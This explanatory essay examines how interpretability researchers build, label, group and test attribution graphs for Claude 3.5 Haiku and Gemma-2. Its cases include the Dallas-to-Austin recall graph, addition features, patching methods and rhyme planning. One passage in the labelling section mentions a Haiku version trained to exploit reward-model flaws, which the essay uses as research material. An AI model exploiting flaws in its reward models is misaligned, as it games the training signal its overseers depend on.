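Pruning determines how complicated the mechanism looks. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for the acronym prompt at three thresholds. The default left 55 nodes, a looser one left 236, and a stricter one left 27 and lowered the completeness score to 0.58. A researcher who starts from 27 nodes will tend to propose a simpler mechanism than one who starts from 236, and neither threshold is the correct one.

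Lindsey and colleagues pruned the graphs of Haiku further to make them easier to explore, after tagging some key nodes so that the pruning would keep them. This is sensible for a display, but it means the published graphs partly reflect what the researchers had already judged important. A tagged node's presence in a graph is therefore not evidence of its influence.

### Labelling features from example texts

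Some features are easy to label because they fire on one word or promote one word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues labeled them using each feature's connections in the graph as well as example texts and promoted tokens. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

Researchers reason in a circle if they label a feature by its connections and then treat those connections as a finding. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They found one feature that clearly represented these flaws, then assigned several less interpretable features to the same theme, partly because these features received strong input from the first one in the graphs. That strong input can't also count as a discovery about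 how features on this theme interact. The researchers also had other evidence for the labels, such as the words that the features promote.

The best evidence on how often labels go wrong comes from addition. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Because the range of inputs is limited, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from example texts alone. One feature fires when one of the numbers being added ends in 6 and the other in 9, but they had labelled it "the sum ends in 5" because a number ending in 5 tended to follow in the texts. A "sum ends in 5" feature would also fire for 2 + 3 or 7 + 8. In the circuit, the "6 and 9" kind of feature feeds the "sum ends in 5" kind, so the wrong label would have merged two steps into one.

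It was hard to see from the texts where the feature fires that it responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. One text is a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the end time is likely to be minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the publication year 1995. Someone skimming these passages would notice the final 5 long before the 6 and the 9.

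Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to distinguish features that respond to approximate sums at different levels of precision. They expect the problem to be much worse for a behavior like refusal, where dozens of features may differ only slightly and nobody can plot every possible input. They still find significant structure using imperfect labels. Such labels seem good enough for a coarse claim, such as that some Texas-related step exists, but a claim about exactly what each step computes needs better evidence than example texts.

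### Grouping features into supernodes

A single concept rarely corresponds to a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers therefore group features into supernodes, which become the boxes in the published diagrams.

The six supernodes in the Dallas diagram are "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "capital" supernode includes four features that fire most strongly on the exact word and others that respond to the concept in several languages. The "Texas" supernode contains features for various Texas-related topics, including the state's law and government. Lindsey and colleagues group these because their shared role on this prompt seems to be to represent Texas in general.

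Researchers have no fixed rule for grouping nodes. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to group nodes that promote each other and have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They also group nodes by similar contexts, promoted tokens or edges, depending on which matters for their claim. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective", and they leave readers to judge the groups' quality rather than measuring it themselves.

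The choice of groups affects the arrows as well as the boxes. The weight of an arrow from supernode S to supernode T is

weight(S→T) = Σ_t f(t) · Σ_s m(s→t) / Σ_t f(t)

where t runs over the features in T and s over those in S. The term m(s→t) is the share of t's input that comes from s, and f(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. If the target is a single output logit, the weight is just the sum of the shares from the features in S.

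One feature in the Dallas example fires on landmarks in central Texas, and the token it promotes most strongly is "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues grouped it with the "say Austin" features, but its example texts would also fit the "Texas" group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "Austin" logit gets 25% of its input from this feature, 35% from the other "say Austin" features, and 20% directly from the "Texas" features. Moving the feature to the "Texas" group would lower the direct share from "say Austin" from 60% to 35% and raise the share from "Texas" from 20% to 45%.

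| Where the landmark feature goes | "say Austin" → output | "Texas" → output |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 60% | 20% |
| "Texas" | 35% | 45% |

Both groupings have the same underlying edges, but the first suggests that a separate output step accounts for most of the effect on the answer, while the second suggests that "Texas" mostly acts on the answer directly.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't explain away a failed prediction by moving a feature to another supernode. They still had freedom in how they labeled and grouped features while looking at the graph, but a hypothesis can come from any source as long as the test is independent of it.

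### The paths in the Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues report four main paths:

- The "Dallas" features, with some contribution from "state", activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin".
- A shortcut runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

The usual summary, Dallas → Texas → Austin, leaves out the shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, although Lindsey and colleagues say that two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning. Someone who wanted to argue that Haiku had memorised the link between Dallas and Austin could have used the same graph and emphasised the shortcut. An arrow between two boxes means that the effect is strong, but it doesn't necessarily outweigh the alternatives.

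The diagram also omits some things the researchers noticed. One late feature fires when "Austin" is likely to come next, and makes it less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure. Researchers also leave out features they consider boring, such as those in an addition problem that only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics. The answer depends on these features, so Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams account for.

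The diagram shows only that, in the local replacement model for this one prompt, with attention patterns fixed, a group of features labelled "Texas" receives input from a group labelled "Dallas" and contributes to the output "Austin". "Dallas" also contributes to that output directly. The diagram doesn't establish that the same happens on other prompts or in Haiku, the original model. To test the claim in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues derived predictions from it, for example that suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but leave "say a capital" largely unchanged, and checked them on that model.

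### Whether this stage is hypothesis-free

Ameisen and colleagues list "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis" among the main benefits of their method. This is accurate for the calculation, since nobody has to tell the software to look for Texas, whereas a researcher who trains a linear probe has to choose the concept first. Graphs can also contradict researchers' expectations, as happened when Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming couplets. They say their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but note that this judgement is subjective and that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison.

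The description fits less well when the explanation involves inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. These features are active in the graph for a question about which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. They receive input from features that fire on almost any conversation with the assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that features for familiar people switch them off. They then computed a graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, focusing on the "can't answer" features. These were inactive or weaker, and they received inhibitory input from "known answer" features.

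The researchers found the suppression because they already suspected it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that adding inactive features by hand makes the method less hypothesis-free. As a possible remedy, they suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on.

Expectations can also enter through the choice of prompts. To test whether Haiku's written reasoning matches its internal computation, Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts for which they already had a clear guess about the result. They note that this does not simulate a harder audit, in which researchers have no strong expectation. So the method searches the active features without a hypothesis, but people with hypotheses choose the prompts and interpret the results.

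### Automating the labels and groups

A program that did the labelling and grouping could remove much of this freedom, or at least apply the same choices to every graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they behave on extra prompts. For each graph, a language model writes four or five of these "probe prompts", which resemble the original prompt but vary its content. The pipeline records where each feature fires on them, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature one of four roles: a detector for one word, a detector for a broader concept, a marker of a relationship, or a "say X" feature. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

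One feature in the Dallas graph shows why it helps to use several probe prompts instead of a single prompt. On the original prompt, the feature activates most strongly on "is", so it could be a detector for that word. On the probes, it activates most strongly on whichever word comes just before "capital", which may be "is", "the" or "as", so under the rules its label is "say capital".

The model was Google's Gemma-2-2B. The pipeline placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the model's Dallas graph into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes and a completeness of 0.70.

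To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 other states, suppressed the features for each state and amplified those from the Dallas graph. The answer changed to "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. (The groups to suppress were automatic in both cases, because people had annotated only the Dallas graph.) The much larger automatic groups therefore gained very little on this test. Across four kinds of question, swaps between all pairs succeeded at these rates:

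| Question | Pairs | Automatic groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These rates count a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search over steering strengths. The random features had a comparable search, so the gap is meaningful, but the rates measure the groups' best-case performance.

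The researcher's choices now come earlier in the process. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on pilot graphs before fixing them, and did not measure how much the results depend on them. The four roles extend the kinds of supernode that appeared in Anthropic's case studies. An earlier post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, traces the project partly to several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand. The probes also build in expectations, because the model that writes them works from a list of concepts that should appear in the graph. One probe for the Dallas prompt is "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The pipeline names features after words in the prompts, so an intermediate step that nobody thought to include would get a misleading name or none.

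Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to make this judgement. The model describes each feature using five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one.

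Patel and colleagues used two scores to compare their pipeline's groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. For the first, another model reads a description of a supernode and tries to pick its one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This score favours the pipeline, which formed its groups from such descriptions. The second score is based on identifying which texts activate a member of the group, and human and automatic groups scored equally, at about 82%. Both scores measure whether a group has a coherent theme, not whether it is a step in the mechanism.

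On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. That is a good result, but the designers already knew the answer to the task. They instruct the model to judge how finely to group features based on the prompt. For example, neighbouring Southern states might share a group on the Dallas prompt while Texas has its own. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, so it does not solve the problem that Ameisen and colleagues had with addition.

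*ADAG* (2026) groups features by what drives them and what they do to the output, instead of by their descriptions. It computes a similarity between two features for each, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and opposite effects on the output therefore score zero and are not grouped together. This would help with the Dallas feature that fires before "Austin" but suppresses it, since a researcher reading its example texts could easily put it in the "say Austin" group. The researcher still chooses which prompts to compare the features on.

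Automation leaves less room to interpret each graph differently, but it gives the people who write the instructions, roles and thresholds more influence over how all the graphs are interpreted. This is still an improvement, because others can rerun a pipeline with different settings and see whether the interpretation changes.

It also shows readers how examples were selected. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were using handcrafted criteria, reviewed the top 10 by hand and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text mentions no water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model is planning ahead, since it goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features might equally help the model choose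 "Fork" only because the word is common in river names. The interpretation is as open to question as one from a graph read by hand, but readers know the example came from a search through 1,000 graphs.

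## How interventions test a graph, and which results are guaranteed

To test the Dallas graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, researchers have to intervene on features that exist only in the transcoder, so they change Haiku's MLP outputs along those features' decoder vectors. They then measure the model's next-token probabilities and the activations of other features, which they compute by applying the transcoder's encoders to the altered residual stream. Some of the agreement they find with the graph is evidence about Haiku, but the rest follows from how the graph and the intervention are calculated and would appear whatever Haiku did.

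### Constrained and iterative patching

An edge in the graph sums everything a cross-layer feature writes before the target, so changing a single layer would test only part of the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore intervene on a range of layers.

Adding or subtracting a feature's decoder vector at each layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 contributes one unit to the output of layer 2 and one unit to the output of layer 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP may write its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. If so, subtracting the unit at layer 2 also stops the layer-3 MLP from writing its own. Subtracting the feature's layer-3 contribution as well removes three units in total, although the feature contributed two. Over many layers the excess can become large.

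Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the model on the unedited prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature s, a factor M by which to multiply its activation, and an intervention layer at which the range ends.
3. For each layer ℓ in the range, add (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ) to the recorded MLP output, where a_s is the feature's activation and d_s(ℓ) is its decoder vector for that layer.
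4. Run the model again with the original attention patterns, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these new values. The MLPs above the range respond freely.

In the example, the output of layer 3 is now its recorded value minus one unit, regardless of what the layer-3 MLP would have computed, so the total removed is two units. M = 0 ablates the feature, and M = −1 sets it to the negative of its normal value. Researchers can change a whole supernode by adding up the changes for its features.

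A later intervention layer includes more of what the feature writes but leaves fewer MLPs free to respond. If the intervention range covers the whole model, no MLP responds, so the experiment does not test how the model reacts.

The trade-off is visible in the 18-layer research model, which completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". According to the graph, its "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through feature groups such as "say DA_" in layers 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the range reached layer 13, and then to shrink as the range grew. The procedure causes the shrinking, because once the range includes the "say DA_" layers, their MLP outputs can't change in response and the suppression no longer reaches the answer through them.

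Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which allows knock-on effects inside the range. After changing a feature, the researcher uses the transcoder to recalculate the later features in the range and passes their new values on. The repeated encoding and decoding can make errors cascade. The test also isn't independent of the replacement model, because inside the range the transcoder's features respond and the original MLPs play no part. Ameisen and colleagues note that iterative patching covers all of a feature's effects "at least according to the replacement model". A knock-on effect inside the range that matches the graph therefore mostly shows that the replacement model is internally consistent. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching the better way to validate edges. According to Hanna and colleagues, the *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by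 default. It also offers constrained patching and a mode for direct effects. Anyone interpreting an effect inside the range needs to know which mode produced it.

### The Dallas tests

On the unedited Dallas prompt, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching to set one supernode at a time to −2 times its normal activation, then measured the other five groups as a percentage of their normal activity:

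| Group inhibited | Groups that fell most | Other groups | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin", to 0% | 88–100% | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin", to 5% or less | 67–93% | Texas 66% |
| "Texas" | "say Austin", to 21% | 100–101% | Austin 6%, no token above 11% |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin", to 18% | 91–100% | Texas 76% |
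| "state" | None below 41% | 41–96% | Austin 91% |

When "Dallas" is inhibited, Haiku still names a state capital, but the wrong one. Inhibiting "capital" instead leads it to name the right state but no capital. One would expect this pattern from a graph in which one path supplies the state and another supplies the instruction to name a capital. Inhibiting "state" has only a weak effect, which also fits the graph, where "state" plays a small role in activating "Texas".

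Lindsey and colleagues then tried to change the answer by swapping the intermediate step. They computed a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features in the position where "Texas" had been. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they set "Texas" to −2 times its normal activation and activated the "California" features at twice the strength they had on the Oakland prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Four more swaps also gave the matching capital:

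| Features swapped in | City in the source prompt | Strength | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three places that are not US states needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their features may fit less naturally into a circuit that was working on a state. (Strengths so far above normal raise a separate question about what the intervention shows.)

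Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap on Gemma-2 (2B), with a slightly reworded prompt. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and the "California" features by 10, and constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21 so that all the features they changed could have an effect. Before the swap, "Austin" was the most likely answer at 44%. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was the most likely at 30%, and "Austin" had fallen to 9%. The swap therefore works with more than one model and more than one dictionary, though the result was much less decisive in Gemma.

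### Why direct edges pass almost automatically

Inhibiting "Dallas" reduces "Texas", as predicted, but whether that prediction could have failed depends on the intervention layer.

Let s be a source feature and t a target feature in a later layer. A researcher multiplies s by M, with attention patterns fixed and the intervention layer set at the layer of t. Every MLP output that t can read then changes by (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ) and by nothing else, because constrained patching holds the outputs at these values. The changes reach t only by linear routes, through the residual stream and the OV circuits of the attention heads. These are the same routes that the matrix J(ℓ) describes in the formula for an edge. If e_t is the encoder vector of t, its preactivation h_t changes by

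Δh_t = Σ_ℓ (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t = (M − 1) · a_s · w(s→t) = (M − 1) · A(s→t)

The result is the edge weight in the graph multiplied by M − 1. In the invented example from the first section, the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" had a weight of 2.0. Ablating "Texas" must lower the preactivation of "say Austin" by 2.0, and setting it to −2 times its normal value must lower it by 6.0. Running the model repeats a multiplication the researcher can do on paper.

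Normalisation makes this slightly inexact. The graph holds the denominators constant, but the original model recomputes them from the altered vector. If an intervention lengthens the vector that t reads by 10%, all of t's inputs shrink by a factor of 1.1. In the example, ablating "Texas" would then leave "say Austin" with a preactivation of about 1.09 instead of 1.2.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and that confirmation is guaranteed when the intervention layer is the target's own. Lindsey and colleagues likewise call it trivial to validate direct effects before the intervention layer.

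A guaranteed result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because it would come out the same even if the researchers had mislabelled both features or the dictionary had learned directions that play no part in Haiku's computation. The equation would still hold if the source's decoder and the target's encoder were two random vectors. Such a test can detect only a software mistake or a large effect of normalisation.

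The guarantee also covers the absence of an effect. If there is no edge from s to t, then A(s→t) = 0 and t doesn't move. "Say a capital" stayed near its normal level when "Dallas" was inhibited, but this was a finding about Haiku only for the "say a capital" features above the intervention layer, where the free MLPs could have changed them.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that predictions about layers above the intervention can fail in two ways. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect that the graph gets right, or an indirect effect, which passes through other features, may not exist in the original model.

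### A chain with numbers

In a hypothetical chain, feature A in layer 2 excites feature B in layer 5, B excites feature C in layer 9, and C raises the logit of a token. The edge from A to B has a weight of 3.0, and B gets another 1.0 from elsewhere, so its activation is 4.0. Each unit of B adds 0.5 to C, which also gets 1.0 from elsewhere, so C's activation is 3.0. Each unit of C adds 1.0 to the logit. No other edges connect these nodes, and the thresholds are low enough to ignore.

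A researcher ablates A with the intervention layer set at layer 5. By the derivation above, B must fall by 3.0, to 1.0. According to the graph, C should then fall to 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, and the logit should drop by 1.5. But between B and C there are MLPs that respond freely, so the original model may do something else:

| What the original model does | B | C | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
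| Nothing yet (before the ablation) | 4.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Uses the mechanism in the graph | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Partly compensates through another component | 1.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Does not use B to drive C | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

B is at 1.0 in all three outcomes, so measuring it can't tell them apart. C and the logit can.

The last row holds even though the graph has an edge from B to C, because the original model has no component B. B's activation measures the residual stream along one direction, and its decoder vector is what the MLPs tended to write when that measurement was high in the training data. The MLPs may have been responding to something else that usually occurs at the same time. If so, lowering the measurement leaves their output, and therefore C, unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues would call this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness.

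Researchers therefore cannot establish a chain by testing its links one at a time. Suppose they ablate A and measure B, then ablate B and measure C, then ablate C and measure the logit, each time extending the range up to the target. All three tests are guaranteed to succeed, even in the model of the last row, where A has no effect on the answer. In the second test, for instance, the researchers subtract B's decoder vector themselves, and C falls because its encoder reads that vector. They never check whether the model's own MLPs would have stopped writing that vector when B fell.

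Setting the intervention layer too late has a similar effect on a test of the whole chain. If the researcher ablates A with the intervention layer at layer 9, B still falls to 1.0, but the MLP outputs from layer 5 to layer 8 are fixed, so the fall can't reach C, which stays at 3.0. This isn't evidence against the graph, because C would stay at 3.0 under every hypothesis. To test the chain, the researcher has to end the intervention by B's layer and measure C or something downstream of it.

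Ameisen and colleagues likewise conclude, more generally, that when a researcher inhibits A, the effect on B comes "for free", so the informative test is what happens to C and the output. In the Dallas case, the fall in "Texas" is therefore the weakest evidence from inhibiting "Dallas". The fall in "say Austin" is stronger evidence, but the graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which can produce part of that fall automatically.

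### What the outputs add

Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's outputs the most important validation. Researchers can read an output without an encoder, a label or a supernode, so errors in the dictionary can't distort the measurement. There are also usually several MLPs between the intervention and the output that aren't held fixed, so the change has to persist through their responses.

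Lindsey and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they add that the artefacts of constrained patching don't affect outputs. A logit depends linearly on the final residual stream, just as a feature's preactivation depends on the stream at its own layer. If the intervention extends to the last layers, the derivation applies to the logit as well, and the intervention is guaranteed to confirm a direct edge from a feature to the output. A fall in "Austin" after the inhibition of late "say Austin" features would therefore be weak evidence for the graph. An effect of "Dallas" features on the answer is stronger evidence, because it has to pass through more of the model.

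An intervention is most convincing when it changes one specific part of the output and leaves the rest the same. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit and others work out the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. Both answers kept the tens digit and changed the last digit, which supports separate paths for size and last digit. The tests don't settle how the last-digit path behaves after losing an input. The 98 could suggest that Haiku added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same reasoning the second answer would be 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology with caution.

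Hanna and colleagues report a similar split in Gemma-2, which normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set its Spanish features to −2 times their normal value, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball, this time about the Boston Celtics. This is one sampled continuation, but it would be unlikely if the intervention had merely disrupted the model.

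Even a specific change in output can be consistent with more than one internal route. Inhibiting "Dallas" made Haiku name Albany or Sacramento, but two-step recall and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin both predict this result. If the model had only the memorised link, removing "Dallas" would also remove the support for "Austin", while "say a capital" would still promote capitals in general.

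Inhibiting "Texas" distinguishes better between the two explanations. The "Dallas" features kept their full activity, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should still have worked, but the probability of "Austin" fell from 98% to 6%. The California swap is also evidence against a memorised link, which would not involve California features. Together these results make it likely that state features contribute to the answer.

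These results don't show that the state is the only route from Dallas to Austin. "Say Austin" kept 21% of its activity when "Texas" was inhibited and none when "Dallas" was, as one would expect if "Dallas" also acts through the shortcut. The comparison is rough, because the same multiple can be a stronger intervention on one group than on another. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2 (2B) also combines a "Texas" step with shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin.

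The swap also doesn't show how the California features produce "Sacramento", because a direct path and one through a "say Sacramento" group would give the same answer. If "California" has both paths, as "Texas" does for "Austin", some of the effect may come from the direct edge, which needs no response from later MLPs.

Measuring an intervention's effects on both the output and internal features can narrow down the routes. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence, and its graph has one path from "Michael Jordan" and another from "sport". Ameisen and colleagues found that ablating either group of features had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the other group. If the two groups formed a single chain, ablating the earlier one would also reduce the later one. The small internal effects could be partly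 guaranteed, for the reason given above, but the large effects on the answer show that the model relies on both groups.

### Testing many features at once

Case studies test a few hand-picked groups. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests on the 18-layer model. The guarantee applies to these tests to different degrees.

In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Of three possible predictors, the influence score, which counts paths of every length, predicted these effects best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. Predictions from the direct edge can succeed automatically when the intervention reaches the last layers. The influence score's advantage over the direct edge is more informative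 because it probably comes from multi-step paths, whose predicted effects might not have occurred in the model.

The second test measured how features affect each other. The researchers ablated the output of a feature in layer i across layers i to i + 2 and recorded the activations of downstream features. Across the 20 prompts, the average Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of the ablation was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 when the two rankings match exactly. Few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or the reverse. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that influence is a fairly good proxy for real effects in the model.

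Much of this correlation may come from the guarantee. A target in layers i + 1 to i + 3 reads only MLP outputs that the researchers have fixed, so its change must equal the direct edge, apart from normalisation. Only targets in later layers test whether the original MLPs pass on an effect as the graph predicts. The 0.72 correlation pools both kinds of target. Since influence has no sign, the researchers also took the absolute value of each effect, so a pair counts as a success even if the target rises when it should fall. A signed correlation for the later targets alone would be a much better test of knock-on effects.

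The third test is the most independent of the graph and doesn't use its edges at all. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared how the two models' internal states shifted at each later layer. They changed one token position at a time by altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or adding a random vector. Attention patterns were frozen in both models, so both carry a change through the attention heads identically. But the original's MLPs and the transcoder's features compute their responses separately, so agreement between them isn't guaranteed.

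One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the shifts had the best possible relative size, so most of the error seems to come from the direction of the shift rather than its size. Across different layers and kinds of change, the similarity after one layer ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

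Agreement then worsened with every further layer. The direction of the shift drifted gradually, but its size could be badly wrong, and the errors in size were worse with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these errors arise because the replacement model freezes its normalisation denominators, while the original model recomputes them. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest ones it built up slightly faster after several layers.

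This decay affects exactly the predictions that are not guaranteed. Knock-on effects take several layers to develop, and Ameisen and colleagues say that the predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers after it. They acknowledge that this seems at odds with the success of their case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies are much less demanding tests. They usually change a whole supernode, check only whether other groups and outputs move in the expected direction, and report the intervention layer with the largest effect. A graph also implies how much each individual feature should change every other, and the third test suggests that many of those finer predictions would fail. The Dallas interventions are therefore much stronger evidence that features for Texas help Haiku to answer "Austin" than that the weights on the arrows are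 accurate.

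## Planning in rhyming couplets: one case from graph to test

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, and the graph showed a different mechanism from the one they expected. Other researchers have since looked for this mechanism in other models, some without using a transcoder.

The prompt is "A rhyming couplet:" followed by "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce such a line by improvising, writing something sensible and choosing a rhyming word only at the end, or by planning, choosing the last word first and composing a line that leads to it. Because language models learn to predict one word at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation. If the model improvised, the graph would show features for the rhyme and features for the meaning jointly promoting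 "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The researchers computed the graph back from "rabbit". The first line ends with "it", and on that word the graph shows features for rhymes with its sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before Haiku writes any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers are unlikely to have read a plan into this graph, because they expected something else. But the planning hypothesis came from the graph, so they still needed to test it.

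### The tests on Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues first steered features on the line break and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhymes. This probability changed strongly, as the hypothesis predicts.

They then steered at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature from a separate poem. This affected the final word only when they steered at the line break.

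A plan should also shape the words that lead up to the rhyme. In a second graph, computed for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku switched to wording that suited the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they had Haiku rewrite the whole line 500 times under each intervention, it restructured the line to reach an ending that matched the intervention.

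Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended in the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku normally writes "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

| Test | Prompt | Features steered | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress or inject at the line break | Same couplet | Planned words and rhymes | Probability of the last word |
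| Steer at every position | Same couplet | "rabbit" and "habit" from the graph, "green" from another poem | Probability of a different last word |
| Effect on "like" | Same couplet | "rabbit" from the graph | Words in the middle of the line |
| Rewrite the line | Same couplet | Planned words and rhymes | Whole line, 500 samples each |
| Inject into 25 poems | New, randomly sampled | "rabbit" from the graph, "green" from another poem | Last word |

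All five tests measure Haiku's own output, so a mislabelled feature later in the circuit can't distort the result. In the tests where Haiku writes a new line, it also has to compute attention patterns for words that weren't in the original run, so those results aren't guaranteed in the way a direct edge is.

The tests are weaker on instrument independence because they all steer features from the transcoder that produced the graph. If the "rabbit" feature also represented something else, such as a general association with carrots, every test that used it would have the same flaw.

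Even the tests on the original couplet produced use-novel data, because nobody knew how Haiku would respond to the interventions when the researchers formed the hypothesis. But these tests support a claim about only one couplet. Only the tests on the 25 poems show whether the effect extends to others, and in those tests the researchers chose which words to inject. They do not report finding and suppressing the word Haiku had planned in each poem.

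"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned-word features in only about half of the poems investigated. It offers two possible explanations: the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. Injecting a word can't show which is right, since it could work in either case.

### What else could produce these results

Injecting a word might steer the line towards that word even if Haiku doesn't normally store a plan on the line break. The "green" feature fires on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it isn't specific to planning. Injecting it could work much like mentioning the colour in the prompt.

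That would explain why "green" appears somewhere in the line. It doesn't explain so well why the word comes last, where it ruins the rhyme with "light". Chance is not a serious rival either, because without steering Haiku would hardly ever end these lines with "green" or "rabbit". (One line shown among the successes for "rabbit" is "Soft and slow like a timid hare". This suggests that the feature carries the idea of a rabbit as well as the word, though it leaves some doubt about what counted as a success.)

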